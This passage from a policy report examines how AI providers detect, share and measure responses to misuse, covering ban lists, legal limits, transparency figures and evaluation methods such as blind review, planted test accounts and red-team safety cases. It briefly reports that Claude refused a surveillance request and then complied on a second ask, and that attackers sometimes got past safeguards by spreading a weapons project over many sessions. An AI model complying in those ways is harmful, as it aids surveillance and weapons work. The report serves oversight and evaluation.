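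The review is the safeguard most at risk. BSR warned that legal pressure to act on every signal could lead companies to act automatically. A company that fears being sued for ignoring a correct signal may find it easier to close every account that others mention.

AI providers could contribute much more to Lantern. In 2025, participants shared 5,641 signals about AI-generated abuse material and related services, up from 327 in 2024. All were web addresses from social media companies, and many led to apps that create fake nude images. For 2026, the Tech Coalition planned to involve more companies that offer AI products.

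### What banks share about customers and merchants

Section 314(b) of the 2001 Patriot Act lets US banks that have registered with FinCEN share information with each other about possible money laundering or terrorist financing, and protects them from lawsuits for doing so. They have to keep the information secure and can use it only for limited purposes, such as reporting a suspicion or deciding whether to keep an account open.

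Information sharing between banks helps because money launderers move funds through several banks, each of which sees only one step. One bank can ask another about a particular transfer without sending it a list of every customer it distrusts. AI providers could ask each other similar questions about a group of linked accounts.

Banks check a Mastercard database called MATCH before they accept a new merchant. When a bank stops processing card payments for a merchant because of fraud, too many chargebacks or certain other problems, it must add the merchant to it within five days. The entry includes the main owners and normally stays for five years.

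An honest shop can end up on the list. One ground for listing is that chargebacks in a single month exceed 1% of sales and total at least $5,000. Suppose a shop makes 2,000 sales in a month, a supplier sends it faulty heaters, and 60 customers each dispute a $100 payment. Its chargebacks that month are 3% of sales and total $6,000. If the bank closes the account, it has to list the shop.

Other banks may still accept her, but many will refuse, and a specialist processor may charge much higher fees. Mastercard doesn't check whether an entry is accurate. Usually only the bank that made the entry can have it removed, and that bank has little reason to spend time on a former customer. Lantern has a similar weakness, because only the company that uploaded a signal can delete it. But a company that receives a wrong signal through Lantern is supposed to find no violation and do nothing.

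Britain's fraud database, Cifas, sets a higher standard. To list someone, a member needs strong enough evidence to report them to the police with confidence, and other members aren't supposed to reject that person solely because of the entry. Anyone who thinks a bank listed them unfairly can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service.

### Should AI companies share a list of banned users?

A list like MATCH, the card industry's shared list of terminated merchants, would show every participating AI provider whom the others had banned. It would work less well for AI users than for merchants. A merchant needs a legal identity and a bank account, so it can't easily return under a new identity, but an AI user may need only a new email address. Someone banned for real misuse would get a new address, while a wrongly banned user would probably keep the old one and be locked out by every participating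 provider.

The reasons for bans also vary too much for companies to share every ban. If Anthropic had immediately shared all of its bans, competitors would have received the 42,000 that it reversed in the first half of 2026, as well as many that had nothing to do with dangerous behaviour.

The earlier rule for choosing between a warning and a ban can show how much stronger the evidence should be for sharing a ban with other companies. In the same invented example, misuse does 100 units of harm. Suppose a shared ban prevents 90% of that harm, while an ordinary ban prevents 80%. Suppose also that a shared ban does 150 units of harm to an innocent user, compared with 30 for an ordinary ban, because she loses every major AI service at once. If p is the probability of misuse, sharing the ban prevents another 10p units of harm on average and adds 120(1 − p). Sharing is therefore worthwhile only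 when p is above about 92%, compared with 42% for an ordinary ban.

If the misuse could do 10,000 units of harm, the same calculation favours sharing when the probability that the user is guilty is above about 11%. So there is a case for sharing suspicions about biological weapons on much weaker evidence than suspicions about fraud. But most users at that probability are innocent, and the calculation assumes that every recipient bans the user automatically. If recipients investigate first, as Lantern requires, they can catch many of the dangerous users without banning most of the innocent ones.

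AI providers should not build a general list of banned users. For a few grave categories, such as biological weapons and planned killings, they could share an account identifier once two reviewers have confirmed the violation. Each entry should include a short reason and an expiry date, and the user should be able to appeal to someone outside the company that made the entry. If the appeal succeeds, every company that received the entry should get the correction. People whose API key or login was stolen should never be listed.

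### Privacy and competition law

US law generally forbids online services from sharing the content of users' messages with outsiders without consent, with exceptions such as emergencies. But a service can usually give account records to another private company. A US provider might therefore be able to share the thief's email address but not his conversation, although courts have not settled how these rules apply to AI chats. A company that received only the address might have no way to check the accusation.

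In the EU, a company can share personal data to prevent fraud if the person's interests don't outweigh its own. But companies may handle data about criminal offences only where a law authorises it, and an entry that reads "banned for fraud" might count as such data. In December 2023, the EU's highest court ruled that a credit agency itself makes an automated decision when it produces a score on which lenders rely heavily. By the same reasoning, the organiser of an AI ban list might be making automated decisions if providers rejected everyone on it.

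Competition law is another reason for each recipient to decide for itself. Competitors may exchange warnings about attackers, but if they agree to refuse the same customers, a court could treat the agreement as an illegal boycott. The legal risk is greatest when the excluded customer is a rival. In April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google announced plans to share information about Chinese attempts to copy their models through the Frontier Model Forum, according to FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026). FDD, a Washington think tank, welcomed the plan as a defence against theft. It may well be one, but the three companies would also gain commercially from excluding Chinese rivals.

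Uncertainty about the law can also stop useful sharing. A 2015 US law protects companies that share indicators of cyberattacks if they first remove unrelated personal information. It lapsed for about six weeks in autumn 2025 before Congress temporarily renewed it. According to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*, a new government council for discussing threats to critical infrastructure lacks the legal protections of its predecessor. Lawmakers could protect companies that share confirmed indicators in good faith without protecting those that spread careless accusations about people.

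### What belongs in a public report

Companies choose which cases to publish, and the choice can serve their interests. Anthropic acknowledges that the cases in its September report "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it has found, so the report can show what kinds of misuse are possible, but not how common they are. *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (Constantin, 2026) notes that Anthropic also uses the report to accuse the Chinese developers Moonshot and DeepSeek, among others, of copying Claude. That accusation may be accurate, but it also helps Anthropic against its competitors.

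Some reassuring details need context too. Anthropic found only one case involving its Fable or Mythos-class models, a copying attempt. Stronger safeguards may explain this, but Fable 5 came out in June 2026, so attackers had less than three months to misuse it before the period ended.

The report includes embarrassing details. In one Chinese surveillance case, Claude refused a request and then complied when the user asked again. In another, it complied over many sessions. A company that wanted only good publicity would have left these out. Outsiders still can't check the conversations, so the most credible cases are those that someone else has documented. Microsoft, for example, had documented one of the espionage group's techniques in July.

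Attackers can also learn from a public report. Anthropic's report shows that spreading a weapons project over many sessions sometimes worked. Professional attackers probably knew this already, and defenders need to know it to look for patterns across sessions. A working prompt or a list of the requests that got through would help attackers much more than this detail does. Anthropic left the specific agents and techniques out of its biology cases.

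BSR suggested that Lantern's organisers share some details only with a select group and publish the rest. AI providers could do the same, sending indicators to affected companies first because an attacker who sees his web addresses in a public report will replace them. Once those companies have had time to search their records and the provider has fixed the weakness, the provider could publish the attacker's method in general terms. If it later finds it blamed the wrong person or company, it should correct the public report and notify everyone who received the indicators.

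## How can anyone tell whether the responses work?

A public report can describe a campaign that a company shut down, but nobody can observe what the campaign would have done otherwise. The same problem applies to every response to a flag, including blocking a request or banning a user, so counting blocks and bans can't show how much harm they prevented.

For common misuse such as fraud, companies can partly test whether their responses work by treating similar cases differently and comparing the results. For rare catastrophes, they have to rely on staged attacks and expert estimates. AI providers publish very little evidence of either kind.

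### What the missing comparison hides

Suppose a provider bans 1,000 people for writing fake bank emails and detects only 100 of them on the service again in the next six months. The provider's own records can't show why it hasn't seen the other 900. Some may have given up fraud because of the ban, while others may have been about to stop anyway, switched to a competitor's model, or opened new accounts that the provider hasn't linked to them. A few may be security trainers who never committed fraud.

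Five measures would give a much better picture than a count of bans.

| Measure | What it means | What Anthropic's and OpenAI's published counts reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Harm prevented | Harm that would have happened without the response, minus harm that happened anyway | Nothing |
| Innocent users affected | Share of refusals, suspensions and bans that hit people who broke no rule | A rough minimum from successful appeals, and error rates for a few checks |
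| Time to action | Time from the first violation to the response | Nothing, except in individual cases |
| Repeat misuse | Share of warned or suspended users who break the rules again within a set period | Nothing |
| Movement to other services | Share of banned users who continue elsewhere | A few cases that investigators traced |

A company should report these measures together, because it can improve one by worsening another. If it banned everyone its checks flagged, it would act fast and see little repeat misuse on the same accounts, but most of the people it banned for rare harms would be innocent.

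Time to action also depends on when the provider starts counting. A provider that counts from the flag may truthfully report that it acts within an hour, even if its check took four months to flag the user. Counting from the first violation that reviewers can find in the stored history would include those months. A median can also hide slow cases. If a provider closes 99 accounts within an hour and one after half a year, the median is under an hour, even though the slow case may be the most important.

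### Letting some blocked payments through

Payment companies have the same difficulty with the payments they block. In *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a talk published in 2018, Manapat explained how Stripe dealt with it. In his example, a company trains a fraud model, uses it to block payments for a year, and then trains a new model on that year's data. The new model does much worse in tests, even though the company built it the same way. The main reason is that the old model had removed much of the fraud from the data, though fraudsters also adapt.

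To estimate how often its blocks were correct, Stripe let through a small random share of the payments it would have blocked, then waited for cardholders to dispute them. In an invented example, Stripe's system would block 10,000 payments, but Stripe lets through 500 of them (5%). Cardholders later dispute 300 of the 500 as fraud. Each of the 500 represents 20 payments, so blocking all 10,000 would have been right about 6,000 times and wrong about 4,000 times. Because the sample is random, the true number of correct blocks could be anywhere from about 5,600 to 6,400.

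The sample also helps to show what share of fraud the system misses. If cardholders dispute another 2,000 payments that scored below the threshold, the system recognised about 6,000 of roughly 8,000 frauds, or 75%. Without the sample, the company would know only about the 2,000 it missed. Stripe's published figure, that it wrongly blocks 0.1% of legitimate payments, must also depend on an estimate of how many of the blocked payments were legitimate.

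This information would cost businesses $38,400, at Stripe's average of $128 per chargeback for the 300 frauds. Manapat compared the cost to a budget for fraud that the company deliberately allows, such as $10,000 a month. He recommended spending most of it on the payments the company is least sure about, and letting through perhaps one in 1,000 or one in 10,000 of those that look almost certainly fraudulent. Analysts then weight each payment by the inverse of its chance of getting through, so a payment that had a one-in-ten chance counts as ten.

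The results become unstable when a payment has a very small chance of being let through. A payment with a one-in-10,000 chance counts as 10,000 payments, so Stripe's accuracy figures jumped whenever one entered or left the 90-day period it was measuring. Repeated attempts can also distort the results, because a thief may try the same card ten times in a row. Manapat therefore recommended deciding once whether to let through or block a whole checkout session, instead of deciding on each attempt. An AI provider would similarly have to randomise by user, because several versions of one request aren't independent cases.

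### What an AI provider can safely randomise

Fully answering a random share of flagged users would be unacceptable for catastrophic misuse, and the provider would learn very little from it. In the earlier example of rare plotters, a check flagged about 1,009 people, nine of whom were planning serious harm. If the provider fully answered a random 5% of everyone flagged, about 50 people would get through, with a 37% chance that at least one was a plotter. Most samples of 50 would contain no plotters, so the provider couldn't distinguish a check whose flags are right 0.9% of the time from one whose flags are never right.

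The method works poorly even for ordinary fraud, because an AI provider gets no equivalent of a chargeback when a fake bank email succeeds. The provider would have helped a possible thief without learning whether he was one.

A provider can safely randomise a choice when it would be content with either option. It could vary the wording of a notice, as an experiment with warnings on Twitter did, or the length of a suspension for a minor violation. Suppose it suspends 10,000 users for one day and another 10,000 for seven. Within 60 days of getting their accounts back, 12% of the first group and 10% of the second break the rules again. The longer suspension probably reduced repeat misuse by between one and three percentage points. With only 500 users in each group, the same difference could easily be due to chance.

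The provider would then have to decide whether that reduction justifies six more days without access for everyone it suspends, including people suspended by mistake. A longer suspension may also lead more people to open a second account or switch to a competitor. Both would look like success if the provider counted only violations on the original account, so it should also count violations on linked accounts and report how many users never came back.

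### Comparing cases on either side of a threshold

A company can sometimes test whether a response works by comparing past requests that scored just above and just below the threshold that triggers it. If a fraud check has a threshold of 0.90, a request that scores 0.901 is hardly different from one that scores 0.899, but only the first gets a response. If users just above the threshold then behave differently from users just below it, the response is the likely cause.

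Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022), in *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, applied this method to 412 million Facebook comments from 1.3 million American adults in the summer of 2022. Cheng worked for Facebook's owner, Meta. A classifier scored comments for violence and incitement. If a comment scored above one threshold, Facebook hid it from anyone who kept the default settings. If it scored above a higher threshold, Facebook deleted it and warned the writer, and also blocked repeat offenders from posting for a day.

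Facebook sometimes deleted a comment below the threshold because users had reported it, and sometimes left up one above it. The researchers therefore divided the change in later behaviour at the threshold by the change in the chance of deletion. For example, if later violations fell by 0.06 per user while the chance of deletion rose by 50 percentage points, the effect of a deletion would be 0.12 fewer violations per user.

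The researchers found that deleting a first offender's comment reduced the number of that user's comments hidden or deleted over the following week by about 0.12, roughly half the average of 0.23 for users just below the deletion threshold. Over 28 days the reduction was 0.19. First offenders also wrote about 4.6 fewer comments in the first week, compared with an average of 13 just below the threshold, but over 28 days the researchers could no longer detect a difference. People apparently went back to commenting as much as before while breaking fewer rules. Repeat offenders improved by similar amounts, though those estimates are less certain. Hiding a comment had no significant effect on its writer's later behavior.

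In threads with 20 or fewer comments, deleting a comment also reduced violations by other people, perhaps because it kept an argument from escalating. Most AI conversations have no other participants, so an AI provider can't expect that benefit.

These results apply only to borderline comments, and people who make explicit threats may react differently. The study also compared deletion with hiding, not with doing nothing, so it may understate the effect of deletion. Because Facebook warned people when it deleted their comments, we can't tell how much of the effect came from the warning. The researchers also counted only the comments that Facebook later hid or deleted as violations, so a user who learned to make threats that Facebook missed would appear to have reformed.

 

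An AI provider could use the same method without answering any extra requests. It would have to keep the scores of requests that fell just below the threshold for a flag, but not their text. For rare harms, there would be too few cases near the threshold to learn much.

Account bans usually depend on a reviewer's judgement instead of a score, and some reviewers are stricter than others. If the provider assigns cases to reviewers at random, it can compare what happened to users who got a strict reviewer with what happened to similar users who got a lenient one. Economists have similarly used differences between judges to study the effects of prison sentences.

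### Checking decisions a second time

None of these comparisons shows whether a particular ban was correct. To find out how often bans are wrong, a provider can give a random sample of decisions to new reviewers who see the evidence but not the original outcome or the first reviewer's notes. If a new reviewer disagrees with the original decision, a senior reviewer decides. The sample should include dismissed flags as well as bans and rejected appeals.

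In the earlier example, the careful and careless providers published the same appeal figures, although the careful one had made 200 mistakes in 100,000 bans and the careless one had made 20,000 mistakes in the same number. A random sample of 500 bans from each would expose the difference, since it would contain about one mistake at the careful provider and about 100 at the careless one.

The careless provider's reviewers had accepted only 10% of appeals from innocent users, so they might recognise only ten of the 100 mistakes. People from outside the company should therefore judge at least part of the sample, with the users' names removed.

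Random samples are less useful for finding dangerous people whom reviewers missed. In the example of rare plotters, reviewers dismissed about 981 flags, one of which belonged to a real plotter. A random sample of 100 would have a 10% chance of including that flag. When the possible harm is this grave and the flags are this few, the provider should have someone review every dismissed flag again.

### Planted cases

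A provider can also create test accounts that behave in a planned way and see what happens to them. Staff shouldn't know which accounts are tests. Some should imitate offenders and others innocent people, such as a security trainer who explains her job in an appeal. Because the provider knows the right outcome for each account in advance, it can measure how often the whole process reaches that outcome and how long it takes. It must make sure no test account leads to a police referral.

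Outsiders can run such tests too. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (October 2026) describes tests using more than 4,000 prompts before and after OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. OpenAI had promised to notify parents about dangerous chats. The testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's account, but received no alerts about those conversations. The institute rated the product an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18, although some protections worked, such as the refusal of explicit sexual roleplay.

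Thirteen accounts is a small sample, but it is informative because none of them produced an alert. If OpenAI's system normally sent an alert in half of such cases, the chance of getting none from 13 independent accounts would be about one in 8,000. The test is weaker evidence about real teenagers, who may use an account for months and give the system more information. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing how often its own planted test cases produce an alert.

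### What happened after a referral?

A provider can't tell from its own records whether a police referral helped, so it has to ask the police. It could send each force a short form one month after the referral and again after six, with a few possible answers: officers couldn't identify the person, found no cause for concern, already knew about the danger, arranged help, removed a weapon, or made an arrest. The provider could then publish the totals without revealing anything about individuals.

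Knowing whether police made an arrest wouldn't be enough to judge whether the referral was right, since a visit without an arrest may have persuaded someone to get help. But if officers found no cause for concern in 190 of 200 cases, the provider should reconsider its criteria.

The cases that reviewers decided not to refer matter just as much. OpenAI learned that it had missed a killer in Tumbler Ridge only because the name became public. An independent body could compare the names from these cases with court records a year later and give the company only the totals. This would require a legal basis and strict limits, because most of these people would have done nothing wrong. With a few hundred referrals a quarter, it might also take years to learn whether people just above the referral threshold are more dangerous than those just below it.

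### Estimating how far safeguards slow an attacker

Developers want to know whether their responses to catastrophic misuse work before any harm occurs. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a hypothetical developer could estimate the risk in advance. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In this one, the developer argues that its AI assistant, with its safeguards, adds no more than a set amount of expected harm.

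The developer starts by hiring a red team, people who try to get past the safeguards. The team works through a list of dangerous requests that experts consider representative, and the developer records how long the team takes. Account bans would keep interrupting the test, so the developer doesn't enforce them. Instead, it tells the team when they would have lost an account and adds time to their total for each ban. A separate "ban evaluation", with different testers, estimates how much time to add. If regaining access took three days and an attacker would lose ten accounts, bans would add a month to the attacker's project.

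The developer then estimates the yearly risk:

risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the expected number of attempts a year, D is the average damage from a successful one, f(t) describes how long people persist before they give up, and p(t) is the chance that someone who spends time t succeeds. The developer calculates the risk without the assistant and again with the protected assistant, and the difference is the risk the assistant adds.

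Safeguards change p(t), an attacker's chance of success after t days. An attacker who makes Q requests a day to an unprotected assistant needs r/Q days to make r requests. If getting past the safeguards for that many requests takes another E(r) days, he needs r/Q + E(r) days to reach the same chance of success, and many people will give up before then.

The red team supplies only E(r). Tests of the model's dangerous abilities help experts estimate Q and the chance of success with an unprotected assistant. Experts have to judge everything else, including how many people will try and how long they will persist.

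In an invented example, 100 people a year attempt an attack, and the safeguards double the time that any piece of work takes.

| How long they persist | People | Chance of success without the assistant | With an unprotected assistant | With a protected assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 60 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 months | 30 | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| 6 months | 10 | 2% | 10% | 4% |
| Expected successes a year | | 0.2 | 2.2 | 0.4 |

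The unprotected assistant adds two successful attacks a year and the protected one adds 0.2, so the safeguards remove 90% of the added risk. But if 20 people instead of ten persisted for six months, and 50 gave up after one month, the protected assistant's figure would double to 0.4. Nobody can survey would-be attackers about their patience, so whether the model looks safe enough to release can depend on a guess about a few people.

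Clymer and colleagues call their model a "toy model" and list six assumptions, some of which they say are false. They argue that a developer can make each assumption cautious enough that the model overstates the risk. The weakest assumption may be that the assistant affects risk only by saving people time. The assistant might also encourage someone to try an attack, or make a successful one more deadly. The model treats attempts as independent, but if one person publishes a way past the safeguards, every other attacker can use it at once. It also assumes that attackers make the same requests in the same order with or without safeguards, but a real attacker would probably change plans.

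The safety case covers only novices with less than $30,000, so it doesn't apply to a government laboratory. It also assumes that an attack takes at least two weeks of work. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that the method is hard to justify when a few requests are enough to do serious harm, so it can't be used for the fake bank email. The formula also leaves out innocent users, so a provider that banned everyone on the slightest suspicion would score very well.

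Despite these problems, the exercise is useful because the developer has to state its guesses, and outsiders can then change them to see how the results differ. It also helps the developer decide how quickly it must respond. In one simulation, a method that defeats all the safeguards suddenly becomes public, and the risk takes three months to exceed the limit. A developer that promises to fix such problems or restrict access within one month would be fast enough in that case, but might not be with more capable models or more attackers.

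### The UK's principles for testing safeguards

*Making safeguard evaluations actionable* aims to connect test results with decisions, so that a developer can set a limit in advance and act when a result exceeds it. Three of its authors work at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models.

The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out a more general procedure in five steps. A developer should:

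1. State what its safeguards must achieve, against which attackers and under what assumptions.
2. List the safeguards, including those that keep attackers off the system altogether and those that keep the other safeguards effective over time.
3. Gather evidence that they work, and have outsiders either collect some of it or assess it.
4. Plan regular new tests, because attackers find new methods.
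5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, show the reasoning to outsiders for criticism, and possibly publish a version without sensitive details.

The most valuable step is probably stating the requirement before looking at the results, because a company that chooses its standard afterward can nearly always find one it meets. The institute wrote these steps with attackers in mind, but a provider could also use them to protect innocent users. It might require that no more than one in 200 bans be wrong, then test this by reviewing a random sample of bans.

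### What a company should publish

A useful minimum would be for the company to publish seven sets of figures every six months. It could do this without revealing a threshold or a private conversation.

| Figure | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings, suspensions and bans, each by reason | Total bans only | EU report counts warnings as suspensions |
| Share of decisions found wrong in a blind review of a random sample | No | No |
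| Appeals, reversals and the median time to decide | Appeals and reversals | Not on its main transparency page |
| Time from first violation to action: the median and the slowest 10% | No | No |
| Share of users who break the rules again within 90 days, including on linked accounts | No | No |
| Police referrals by country and reason, with outcomes | No | One total, for one quarter |
| Results of planted cases, including innocent ones | Not for account decisions | Not for account decisions |

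The company should also report how many users it has and any change to its rules or checks during the period. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether a rise in bans reflects more misuse, more users or a stricter check. No single company can measure how many offenders move to other services, but each could report how often another company's warning led it to an offender.

Anthropic made 15,079 reports of child sexual exploitation in the first half of 2026. Of these, 12,614 came from matches with known images, 2,018 came from a classifier that looks for new ones, and 193 concerned matters such as grooming or trafficking. These categories add up to 254 fewer than the total, and Anthropic doesn't explain the difference. Its breakdown still helps readers judge how reliable the reports are, because matches are the stronger evidence. Anthropic could break down its 11.4 million bans by reason in the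 same way.

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives counts of government requests and child safety reports. The first count is useful to people worried about surveillance, but neither measures how well OpenAI treats the users it flags.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires somewhat more. Under Article 15, companies must report complaints, reversals, the median time they took to decide, and indicators of how accurate their automated tools are. But Anthropic's report covers only some features of Claude.ai.

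Publishing the time to action for weapons cases could help attackers by showing how long they are likely to have before the company acts. The company could instead give that figure to an independent auditor and publish only whether it met its target. Companies have much less reason to withhold error rates, which matter mostly to innocent users. An auditor should also choose the random sample, because a company that picks its own cases can make its error rate look lower than it is.

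OpenAI's promised Community Safety Report could fill some of the gaps. The first edition will cover July to December 2026, and a new one will follow every six months. According to Rijo, it will explain how OpenAI detects, investigates and responds to violence and other dangers, give anonymised examples, and include "relevant data" on how well the safeguards work. OpenAI has promised "meaningful findings", but it will decide what counts as meaningful, and it hasn't committed to publishing the number of bans, the number of chats it ends automatically, referrals by country, or error rates for the system that estimates users' ages.

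Examples of successful interventions would be the easiest for OpenAI to publish but the least informative, because OpenAI would choose them. It still has time to collect better evidence by asking the police what came of the 200 or so referrals it made between July and September, and by having outsiders review a random sample of its bans. It could then publish both results in the first edition, whatever they are.
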